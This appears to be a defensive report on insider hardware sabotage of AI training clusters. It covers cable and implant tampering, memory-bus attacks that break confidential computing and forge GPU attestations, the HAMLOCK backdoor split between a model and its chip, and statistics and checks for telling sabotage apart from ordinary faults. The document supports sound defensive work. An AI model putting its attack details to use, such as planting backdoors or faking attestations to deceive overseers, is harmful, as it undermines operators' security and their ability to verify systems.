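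A supplier, a shipper or a technician who fits spares could swap a genuine part for a tampered one. The closest public example is in the NSA's internal catalogue of surveillance tools, which included implants for cables. The replacement may have a different serial number, a slightly different signal, or a different structure under X-ray. The serial number is the weakest evidence of the three because a careful forger can copy it.

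### Unrecorded links

An unrecorded link is a physical connection in the cluster that is missing from its cabling plan. It could be an extra cable or a small radio transmitter, and it is usually meant to move data out of the cluster while avoiding the exits that the operator monitors.

The danger from an unauthorized link depends on its speed. At one gigabit per second, the speed of the management network in NVIDIA's design, a link carries a terabyte in a little over two hours. At one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines with access to the weights, so that stealing a whole model would take too long to be practical. But the cap does not limit data that leaves by another route.

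Much of the relevant technical work is about verifying international agreements on AI, where an inspector must be sure that a data centre isn't running secret workloads. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording a digital fingerprint of everything that crosses the wires between a cluster and the outside world. Their design also removes some signals that a sender could hide in permitted traffic, such as messages encoded in the timing of packets or in the polarisation of light in a fibre that normally uses only brightness to carry data.

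This is a specification, and they estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months. Their method assumes that all traffic goes through the monitored wires. They explicitly don't try to solve the hardest problem for physical security, which is the physical monitoring needed to rule out secret communication devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, cameras, barriers and sensors for a similar gap in its own proposal.

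A company looking for an insider's link is in a better position than a treaty inspector, because the company wants the link found and can open every rack. An extra cable occupies a port or joins another cable, and someone must have been in the room to install it. A wireless transmitter has no cable to trace, but it needs power and emits radio waves while sending. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless equipment from the most sensitive areas, so any transmission there would be suspicious.

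### Implants on boards and inside connectors

A hardware implant is a component added to finished equipment to observe, alter or transmit signals. It may be on a circuit board or inside a connector, and it could serve any of the five purposes, depending on which signals it can reach. The Soviet typewriter bugs are the best-documented example.

An implant has to be close enough to a signal to sense or change it, and it usually needs power. Meeting these requirements tends to leave traces. Extra material shows up in an X-ray. An added connection changes a wire's impedance (its opposition to a changing electrical signal). The implant may also draw a little current and disturb radio waves inside the case.

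Researchers have detected several of these effects in the laboratory. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* reviews experiments in which one team used radio waves to detect tampering in a running rack server. Another team detected probes on a board's wires through changes in impedance. A third measured the power supply network of a reprogrammable chip and detected when someone had added resistors or polished the chip's package. These experiments tested individual servers, boards and chips. In a hall with thousands of servers, even a low rate of false alarms would give inspectors many to investigate.

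Workers at a factory, shipper or repair centre are best placed to fit an implant, because they can open the equipment without arousing suspicion. An on-site technician would need time alone with a server removed from its rack.

### Management controllers, power and cooling

An insider might target a baseboard management controller because altering it could let them stop the server, change how it starts up, or open a way in from the management network. Security software running on the server might miss all of this. The operator has a better chance of detecting it by comparing the controller's firmware with the manufacturer's version and by checking traffic on the management network. Harris and Harris warn about these controllers, but their warning is not based on a known attack against a cluster.

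Interfering with power or cooling can stop a cluster or slow it down. Accelerators slow down when they overheat or can't draw enough power, and one slow accelerator holds up the rest. Electricians and cooling engineers have the access to do this, though they may never have permission to open a server. Temperature, power and clock-speed readings would all show the effect, but a clogged filter can produce much the same readings as a valve that somebody has partly closed.

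### Devices on the memory bus and PCIe

The most detailed public demonstrations of tampering involve the wiring inside a server. The memory bus connects the main processor to its memory modules, and PCIe connects the processor to components such as GPUs. A device on either connection can read the data passing through, and some devices can also change it.

Confidential computing is meant to make this kind of access useless. The processor encrypts data in a protected part of memory, called a trusted execution environment, so that even the company running the server can't read it. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware and software that a customer can check remotely. Between September and October 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that undermined these protections with devices on the memory bus.

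WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that the encryption is deterministic. The encrypted value *c* depends only on a key *k*, the memory address *a* and the data *m*:

*c* = *E<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *m*)

Writing the same data to the same address again puts the same encrypted value on the bus. An observer can't decrypt the value directly but can see that it has repeated. Intel explains in its account of WireTap that when only a few values are possible, the observer can build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original data. WireTap used this method to recover the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations.

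Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of only monitoring it. In The Hacker News (2025), the researchers describe a device that behaves normally at first and later redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt protected data or replay old data. The device worked on both Intel and AMD servers and cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work.

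Both of these attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory, according to an article quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works on DDR5, which newer servers use. The researchers report that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They took a signing key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully up to date, and could then forge attestations. They also recovered signing keys from software running in the protected memory of AMD's newer server processors.

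In the result closest to AI, Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. This let them run GPU work without protection while a remote customer saw apparently valid proof that the protection was on. They tested this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and on a front end for a large language model. It was a laboratory demonstration on software for using models and did not involve a training cluster.

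Smith and Ingram describe an older attack, Hermes (2021), in which researchers with physical access to a GPU extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic. This was also done on inference hardware, which runs finished models. The H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts this traffic, so the original method shouldn't work when the mode is on, but a company training its own model on its own machines may see little reason to turn it on.

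In a training cluster, an accelerator's own memory is a much harder target than a processor's, because it is inside the same package as the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes even an authorised tap there as very difficult to install. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs relies on the main processor's trusted execution environment, which TEE.fail broke. They add that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

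Intel likewise says such attacks are outside the scope of its processors' memory encryption, which gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed memory when the attacker has physical access. This is hard to reconcile with *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which describes the hardware as detecting replayed, corrupted or remapped memory. Intel's account is safer to rely on, since a manufacturer has little reason to understate its own product's protections. Intel says an optional integrity mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode would do less against TEE.fail, which only needs to read memory, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

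TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A floor technician typically has physical access to the server but no login that gives control of the kernel, while an administrator often has the login but works elsewhere. One person with both would be much more dangerous than either. According to the article that Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes, so the physical part may not need a long visit.

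KU Leuven says Battering RAM can be carried out without leaving a trace, for instance by maintenance staff. This seems too strong for a well-run site. The server's software may record nothing unusual, but an inspector could find the device while it is installed. Installing it also requires opening the server, which takes it out of service and may break a seal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. KU Leuven's claim is more convincing for stolen keys, because the attacker can remove the device after taking a key and use the key elsewhere, and a later inspection of the server may find nothing. The operator would have to rely on records of who opened the server, or notice a second machine using the same identity. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting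 only processors that are known to be in secure places, which is easier for an AI company with its own building than for a customer renting machines.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry of a chip, made during design or manufacture. It often has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. Some Trojans add circuitry to leak a secret or change a result, while others only weaken existing circuitry, for example by thinning a wire so that the chip fails early.

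*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) lists employees, foundries, suppliers of ready-made circuit designs and makers of design software among those who could insert a hardware trojan. The relevant insider therefore works for a supplier, and the accelerators may contain the trojan before the data centre hires any staff.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack specifically on neural networks that splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attacker changes the model slightly so that a chosen pattern in an image, such as a small square, produces unusually large values at up to three points in the network. A Trojan in the chip detects those values and changes the model's answer. The model gives the right answer on a chip without the Trojan, so inspecting the model alone doesn't reveal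 the attack.

They tested this on four standard image collections with small image-recognition models. With the altered hardware, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 0.6% without the alteration. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Two established methods for finding backdoored models flagged none of their models, and several methods for finding suspicious images did no better than guessing.

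The evidence about the hardware is weaker. Amgain and colleagues used chip-design software to estimate that the Trojan needs as little as 0.01% extra area and power. They call it practically impossible to detect because normal variation between chips is larger than that. But they inferred this from the estimate and did not run any hardware detection tests.

HAMLOCK also doesn't carry over easily to a training cluster. It targets finished models on specialised chips for small devices, and Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial GPUs from the attack's scope. The attacker has to adjust the model after training and, if the chip runs many models, also control the software that assigns work to the chip's circuits. In a training cluster, the weights change at every training step, so it would be difficult to keep particular weights matched to particular circuits.

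A single bad chip would also have limited influence on a large run. If one of *N* accelerators holding copies of the model adds an error *e* to its gradient, the average changes by *e*/*N*, which is a ten-thousandth of the error when there are 10,000 accelerators. An error large enough to matter after averaging would probably be large enough for simple checks to catch. A Trojan in every chip of a batch would avoid this dilution, and comparing the chips with each other would not reveal it because their results would agree. This is one reason to compare them with a known-good reference from outside the batch.

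The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "tampering" more broadly, to mean interfering with an AI system's development to change how it behaves later. It concludes that whether this is feasible in practice has not been established. HAMLOCK shows that inspecting the weights is not enough if the hardware is suspect, but it doesn't settle the question of feasibility for large models.

There is no general test for Trojans. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds it unclear what would make rival states confident in the same AI hardware, and notes that open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips. Some more limited methods exist for chips far simpler than a modern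 accelerator. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) presents a way to screen microcontrollers without damaging them, by measuring their power use. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors* describes a checker that sits between a processor and its memory and monitors how the processor fetches instructions.

### Traces and detection methods

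The table lists the traces each class of tampering may leave and the methods that could find them. Time-domain reflectometry, in the first row, locates changes in a cable by sending a pulse down it and reading the echoes. None of the evidence in the last column comes from deliberate tampering with a training cluster.

| Class | Possible traces | Detection methods | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
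| Damaged or degraded cables | Dead links, repeated packets, weak signal, visible damage | Error counters, time-domain reflectometry, visual inspection | Cases outside AI |
| Wrong or swapped connections | Unexpected device at the far end, lost capacity | Comparison with the cabling plan, bandwidth tests | Innocent wiring mistakes |
| Substituted cables and transceivers | Wrong serial number, altered signal, different internal structure | Provenance records, signal measurements, X-ray | NSA catalogue |
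| Unrecorded links | Occupied ports, extra cables, radio signals | Physical inspection, cameras, radio sweeps | Proposals for verifying treaties |
| Implants on boards or in connectors | Extra material, changed impedance, extra power use | X-ray, impedance and radio measurements | Espionage cases, laboratory tests of detection |
| Altered management controllers | Changed firmware, odd management traffic | Firmware checks, attestation, network monitoring | Expert warnings |
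| Power and cooling interference | Abnormal temperature, power or clock speed | Sensor records, inspection of the plant | Expert warnings |
| Devices on the memory bus or PCIe | Extra object in the server, broken seal, downtime, one identity on two machines | Visual inspection, seals, access records, lists of approved processors | Laboratory attacks on servers and inference hardware |
| Hardware Trojans | Small changes in power or timing, wrong results under rare conditions | Comparison with a known-good reference, chip imaging, repeated calculations on different hardware | Simulated chip changes with image models at inference |

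## How could sabotage be told apart from ordinary hardware failure?

Most traces of tampering, such as slow links, dead machines and wrong results, also appear when hardware wears out. To recognise sabotage, an operator first has to know how often equipment fails without interference. Guo and Tomlinson list insider sabotage and silent data corruption as separate threats, but the two can look identical during a training run.

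### How often large clusters fail

Meta has published some of the most detailed figures on training interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Both papers attribute about 78% of interruptions to hardware.

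| Cause | Llama 3 run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| PCIe devices | Not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), including other numerical errors |
| Everything else | 104 (24.8%) | 230 (33.9%) |
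| Total | 419 | 678 |

The Llama 3 report prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.

Assuming eight GPUs per server, interruptions fell from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in the Llama 3 run to 2.3 in the later job. The causes also changed. Memory is now the biggest problem, because Meta's engineers fixed some of the faults in the GPUs' computing circuits and removed misbehaving GPUs more aggressively. PCIe faults went from negligible to 18%, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. An operator relying on the older list would have found that jump suspicious, so the baseline needs regular updating.

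A symptom can reveal little about its cause, as ByteDance's records show. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs. InfiniBand errors made up 2.9% of the incidents. Most failures came with an error message, and engineers typically located the fault within 2 to 15 minutes. But more than 10% of incidents were "implicit" failures, in which a job hung, slowed down or produced bad numbers without a clear error. Of 26 hangs in large jobs over one month, 21 came from the infrastructure and five from the engineers' own code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the code.

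Operators often remove a faulty machine without finding out what was wrong with it. ByteDance's system will remove a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one, because thousands of GPUs could sit idle during the search. In the Llama 3 run, automation handled nearly all problems, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. This practice helps defend against sabotage because it removes a tampered machine whether or not anyone suspects tampering. But the machine may then be sent for repair or scrapped without anyone examining it for evidence.

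### Why rare faults become routine

Suppose that each of *n* links has a probability *p* of failing on a given day, and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure that day is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If links fail independently, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given day, a network of 10,000 links has about a 9.5% chance of at least one failure that day. With 100,000 links, the chance is 63%. Over a 54-day run, the smaller network would have a 99.5% chance of at least one failure.

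Real links seem to be less reliable than that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that 0.057% of links between servers and switches fail each month. That is about 1 in 53,000 per day, so 10,000 links would have a 17% chance of at least one failure each day. *MCCL* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic calculation, in which each link lasts five years on average and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first failure in less than half an hour.

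Counting all causes and not just links, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, though they call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. Scaling up the failure rate of their 32,000-GPU job to 100,000 GPUs gives one every 50 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a separate estimate of 30 minutes. An operator of a cluster this size should therefore expect roughly 30 to 80 failures a day without any sabotage.

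Many more faults are too brief to stop anything. In a link flap, a connection drops and then comes back. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes networks with millions of links, where several links between switches sometimes flapped each minute during training. OpenAI's network protocol spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any that lose data, so the flaps had no measurable effect and the company didn't prioritise repairing the links.

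The same design should make it harder for a saboteur to slow a run by damaging a cable, but it doesn't protect completely. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a glitch in a single transceiver that cut the speed of a 50,000-GPU job by about a quarter for a minute. Tolerating faults also weakens security in one respect, because nobody hurries to inspect a damaged link when its repair isn't urgent.

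### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption, in which hardware computes a wrong result without raising an error, is the ordinary fault most similar to deliberate corruption of a training run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes it mainly to hardware defects that show up only under certain conditions or after enough use. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that training pushes chips hard enough to expose defects that factory tests would probably miss.

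Whether a defective chip makes a mistake can depend on the numbers it is processing, its temperature, its voltage and its age. Meta (2025) says a device may pass every test for months before it starts to fail. The company puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have around 100 faulty ones.

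Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM*. Meta attributed six interruptions in the Llama 3 run to the same problem. In the later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. Seven is fewer than Meta's general rate would suggest for 32,000 GPUs. Earlier testing may have removed most of the bad chips, or some bad chips may have escaped notice.

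In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) added errors to small training runs. Some errors spread as invalid numbers or caused short spikes in the loss, a measure of the model's error. Others left the model with permanently different weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that the loss can stay close to normal while the weights drift away from their correct values. A normal-looking loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is sound.

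The location of an error also matters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in one part of the model's attention calculation had lasting effects when they occurred while the model was processing its input. When errors occurred while the model was computing gradients, the size of the numbers mattered more than the location. The models tested had about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Random errors are also an imperfect guide to sabotage, since a saboteur would presumably aim for a particular effect.

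Meta tests its whole fleet for these defects. One tool, Fleetscanner, runs dedicated tests during maintenance and reaches every machine within 45 to 60 days. Another, Ripple, runs much shorter tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. They catch a faulty chip only if it makes a mistake during a test, so operators also need checks on the training itself.

### Timing each step

In synchronous training, all the accelerators wait for the slowest one, so the whole cluster appears slow. This makes it hard to find the slow accelerator by measuring how long each one takes.

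Salpekar and colleagues identify the slow GPU by measuring how long each GPU spends in the shared exchange of data. The GPU with the shortest time is usually the one delaying the others, because it joins the exchange last. For example, if most GPUs finish their calculations after 1.0 seconds, one finishes after 1.2 seconds, and the exchange ends for all of them at 1.3 seconds, then most GPUs spend 0.3 seconds in the exchange and the slow one spends only 0.1.

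One diagnostic tool was tested on about 1,500 failures deliberately caused in jobs that used hundreds of GPUs. It named the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of possible servers in the rest. All of these failures made the job hang, so the test didn't measure how well the tool finds a server that is only slightly slow.

A job that hangs never finishes its step, so an operator also needs a time limit. Wan and colleagues say the limit is usually 30 or 60 minutes, which is a long time for thousands of GPUs to sit idle. *Mycroft* (2025) calls these hangs gray failures, because training stops without any obvious alert.

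Choosing a threshold for slowness is difficult because there are so many accelerators. If step times followed a normal distribution, a rule that flagged anything more than three standard deviations slower than average would flag about 135 of 100,000 healthy accelerators at every step. Requiring the same accelerator to stay slow for many steps removes most of these false alarms, but slowdowns with innocent causes can also last. According to *MCCL*, slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. The Llama 3 run's speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. Lablup cites research that found slow workers in 42.5% of jobs, mostly because of unevenly divided work and software pauses.

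Some operators don't collect the necessary data. Lablup studied a cluster of 504 GPUs that had no timing data for individual training steps, so staff found slow machines only by noticing that some sessions ran slower than others.

### Alarms on the gradients

Wrong results don't necessarily take longer to compute, so finding them requires checks on the numbers. One common check uses the norm of the gradient, which measures its overall size:

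‖*g*‖ = √(*g*<sub>1</sub>² + *g*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *g<sub>m</sub>*²)

where *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>m</sub>* are the gradient's entries. The norm usually changes gradually, so a sudden jump suggests that something is wrong. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, ByteDance's system monitors both the loss and the gradient norm for fivefold spikes.

Engineers also check for NaN, short for "not a number", which a computer produces when a calculation has no valid answer. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself a NaN, so a single one can spread through the averaged gradient to every accelerator. It is then easy to detect but hard to trace, because every machine has it. Checking each accelerator's gradient before averaging makes the source much easier to find. This check also catches large errors that averaging over thousands of accelerators would dilute.

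Operators often reduce the damage by clipping, which shrinks any gradient values that exceed a set limit. Clipping and alarms do little about wrong values that stay within the normal range. Meta says such errors can take weeks or months to have a visible effect. Large jumps don't prove a hardware fault, because a bad batch of training data or a coding mistake can also cause them.

### Repeating the calculation

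Doing a calculation twice and comparing the answers can catch errors that look plausible. Repeating every calculation would roughly double the computation needed for training, so researchers have tried to repeat less. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat only the latest training step, and only after an alarm. Xia and colleagues repeat the especially sensitive part of the attention calculation and add monitoring and adjustments elsewhere. This kept their small models close to an error-free run and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

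Meta describes another method, in which spare "shadow" machines repeat randomly chosen steps. If the shadow and the original disagree, training stops and engineers investigate those machines. Suppose that an operator rechecks a random fraction *r* of a machine's steps and the machine corrupts *k* of them. The chance of rechecking at least one corrupted step is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the operator rechecks a random 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of catching a machine that corrupts 100 steps and a 95% chance of catching one that corrupts 300. Random rechecking is therefore good at finding persistent corruption but poor at finding a single wrong step. Because the steps are chosen at random, an insider also can't know in advance which ones the operator will check.

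When a computation is repeated to check its result, the second run should use a different machine. A chip with a permanent defect or a hardware Trojan may make the same mistake twice, and the two wrong answers would then match.

Comparing machines' results is hard because computers round, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. With four significant figures, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so two machines that are working properly can produce slightly different results from the same calculation.

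Deterministic replay removes this problem by repeating a stretch of training with the same data and order of operations. Healthy machines of the same type should then produce bit-for-bit identical results. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that does this on individual servers. They turn off some speed optimisations, run a fixed number of steps, and look for servers whose checkpoints differ from the rest.

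| Result of the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every machine repeats the error | Bad training data or code, or a flaw that all the hardware shares |
| One machine disagrees with the others | A defect or an alteration in that machine |
| The error doesn't return | An intermittent hardware fault, which may come back under other conditions |

Replay with an earlier copy of the code would also help to find software sabotage of the kind that ByteDance alleged against its intern.

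Intermittent faults are the hardest to diagnose. *Silent data corruption*, a practitioner's notes, recommends restarting from a checkpoint to see whether the problem happens again, and treats invalid numbers that don't return as a likely sign of silent corruption. This test suggests a cause but doesn't identify the faulty machine. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines in one case. Meta sometimes runs short training jobs on smaller and smaller groups of machines until only the faulty one is left. Halving the group each round would isolate one server among 4,096 in 12 rounds, but the method fails if the fault stops appearing partway through.

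### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, in which a computer combines two grids of numbers to make a third. A simple property of this operation lets the computer check the answer without repeating the whole calculation. Meta calls this general approach algorithmic fault tolerance and includes it among its defences against silent corruption. Meta says it has worked with minimal overhead in training on ordinary processors.

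Take two small matrices, *A* and *B*, and their product *C*:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, first row | 1 | 2 |
| *A*, second row | 3 | 4 |
| *B*, first row | 5 | 6 |
| *B*, second row | 7 | 8 |
| *C*, first row | 19 | 22 |
| *C*, second row | 43 | 50 |

Each entry of *C* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. The bottom-left entry, for instance, is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43.

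To check *C*, we first add up the columns of *A*, which gives (4, 6). Multiplying this row by *B* gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72). These must equal the column totals of *C*, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

Suppose a faulty chip produces 45 in place of 43. The first column of *C* then adds up to 64 when it should be 62, so the error is in that column. A similar check finds the row. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these totals gives the correct row totals for *C*, which are 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The second row of the faulty *C* adds up to 95, which is 2 too many. The error is therefore in the second row and first column, and subtracting 2 corrects it.

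The check adds little arithmetic when the matrices are large. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ additions and multiplications, while checking the columns takes about 4*n*². The check therefore adds a fraction 2/*n*, or about 0.05% when *n* is 4,096. The real overhead is higher because the chip also has to move the numbers. Rounding is a bigger problem, because it means the totals will rarely match exactly. The operator has to allow a small difference, and the check misses errors smaller than that.

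Plain totals are better at catching random faults than sabotage, because someone who controlled the chip could arrange errors that cancel out. Freivalds' algorithm addresses this by picking a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and checking whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. If the arithmetic is exact, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most one half, however someone chose the errors. The chance that it passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million. The operator must choose *r* after the chip has committed to its answer, and run the checks on hardware that the saboteur doesn't control.

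Neither version proves that the whole training step is right, because the totals will still match if the numbers in *A* were wrong before the multiplication.

### Why most sabotage alarms would be false

These checks can show that a machine is faulty, but a deliberately damaged cable slows a job in the same way as a worn one. Suppose an operator writes a rule to flag faults that look deliberate, and it flags 90% of sabotage and only 1% of ordinary faults. If one fault in 10,000 is sabotage, the rule will raise about 111 false alarms for every act of sabotage it catches.

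Out of a million faults, 100 are sabotage and the rule flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary faults, which is 9,999. The probability that a flagged fault is sabotage is therefore

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the flags are wrong because ordinary faults are so much more common than sabotage.

The rule is still useful, because a fault it flags is about 90 times as likely to be sabotage as it was before the flag. The false alarms may also be manageable. At 80 failures a day, the rule would produce fewer than one false alarm a day, and a security team could investigate each one. Applying the rule to link flaps as well, at three a minute, would add 43 false alarms a day, so it makes sense to reserve it for faults that need a repair or affect training.

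All three numbers are invented for illustration. An operator could estimate the 1% by applying the rule to past faults and assuming nearly all of them were innocent. It could estimate the 90% by asking a trusted team to plant harmless test faults, much as Salpekar and colleagues did for their diagnostic tool. That estimate would cover only the kinds of sabotage the team thought of.

Nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 figure, because there are no confirmed cases. It should also change with circumstances. If a credible warning raised it to 1 in 100, a flag from the same rule would be right about 48% of the time. By this reasoning, it made sense for the NSA to search the Moscow embassy's equipment after a tip, but searching every embassy every year would have been hard to justify.

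### Evidence that points to a person

Further evidence can raise the probability much more than a better alarm could. Bayes' rule gives the calculation in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (how often sabotage produces the evidence / how often ordinary faults do)

After the flag, the odds of sabotage are about 0.009. Suppose investigators then find a pattern that would appear in half of sabotage cases but only 1 in 200 ordinary ones. This multiplies the odds by 100, to 0.9, or a probability of about 47%. A separate piece of evidence that is ten times as common in sabotage would raise the probability to 90%, but only if the two pieces are independent. For example, finding that faults happen on one technician's shift and that they happen on machines he repairs may not provide two independent pieces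 of evidence.

The most useful pattern would be faults that cluster around one person. Suppose that 20 technicians each look after 5% of the machines, and that six of ten flagged faults occur on one technician's machines. If faults were scattered at random, the chance of this happening to a particular technician would be about 1 in 360,000. But investigators would have noticed the same pattern for any of the 20, so the relevant chance is that it happens to any one of them, which is about 1 in 18,000.

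Ordinary faults aren't scattered at random, so this pattern may be less damning than it looks. In the cluster that Lablup studied, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that staff withheld a server from training. The 37 numerical interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues reported came from seven servers. If one technician happened to look after several of those servers, a count of interruptions would make him look guilty, so it is fairer to count each faulty machine once.

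Technicians can also cause clusters of failures innocently, in the course of ordinary repairs. Araujo and colleagues report that repairing one link disturbs neighbouring links and makes them flap, or repeatedly drop and reconnect. A skilled technician may also have more failures on his record than his colleagues if managers send him to the most difficult machines.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | A useful comparison |
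|---|---|---|
| Faults follow one technician | Difficult assignments, clumsy repairs | Colleagues who did similar repairs on similar machines |
| Faults follow one shift | Midday heat, more maintenance during the day | The same hours when different staff are working |
| Faults follow one location | Poor cooling, a shared switch or power supply | Neighbouring racks with the same equipment |
| Faults follow one delivery of parts | A manufacturing defect | Parts of the same model from another delivery |
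| Faults begin soon after a visit | A loose connector, a disturbed cable | Similar visits by other people |
| Faults occur only in important runs | Heavier use of the hardware | A test job that works the hardware equally hard |

The order of events helps too. A machine that was failing before a technician's first visit is poor evidence against him, but a series of healthy machines that fail shortly after his visits is more worrying. Investigators can use work-order records to make this comparison only if the recorded times are accurate and someone other than the technician can confirm them.

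Engineers can also move a suspect part to another machine. If the fault moves with the part, the part is probably bad. If the fault stays behind, the cause is more likely in the original machine or its surroundings. Neither result shows intent, but either one leaves less equipment to examine. An added component inside a part would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than any of these patterns, because ordinary wear doesn't add components.

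## How can measurements reveal altered wiring?

Measuring the wiring directly may reveal a change before it does any harm, whereas checks on a training run start from a symptom, such as a slow step or a wrong number. The cheapest method is to compare the actual connections with the cabling plan. More detailed measurements track signal quality on each link or record the echoes that return along a cable, and can find alterations that leave every cable in its proper port.

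### Comparing the network with its plan

Software can query most network devices for their connections. On Ethernet, under a standard called the Link Layer Discovery Protocol, each device regularly sends a short message out of every port, giving the device's name and the port's number. On InfiniBand, management software queries one device, then its neighbours, and so on until it has covered the network. Both methods produce a list of links, with the device and port at each end.

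Comparing the list with the plan shows which planned links are missing or broken and which listed links are unexpected. Suppose the plan connects port 1 of switch A to port 1 of switch B, and port 2 to port 2. If somebody swaps the two cables at switch B, both planned links go missing and two unexpected ones appear, from A1 to B2 and from A2 to B1. A technician can see from this which cables to move back.

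NVIDIA makes a program for this comparison, the Cable Validation Tool. Small monitoring programs on the switches and servers check their links every 10 seconds and report any change to a central server. The main wiring alerts are:

| Alert | What it means |
|---|---|
| Wrong neighbour | The cable leads to a different device from the one in the plan |
| Wrong port | The cable leads to the right device but the wrong port |
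| Extra cable | A connected cable is not in the plan |
| Unknown neighbour | The link works, but the device at the far end hasn't identified itself or isn't in the plan |
| Media unplugged | The port has no cable or transceiver in it |

NVIDIA lists these alerts for InfiniBand and Ethernet but not for NVLink, its scale-up network. According to NVIDIA's *P2P File*, which describes the format of the cabling plan, the tool takes the NVLink connections inside GB200 and GB300 racks from a built-in list for each rack type. The tool can still report dead links and high error rates on these connections. But the operator has to rely largely on the manufacturer's map and assembly for the thousands of copper cables at the back of each rack.

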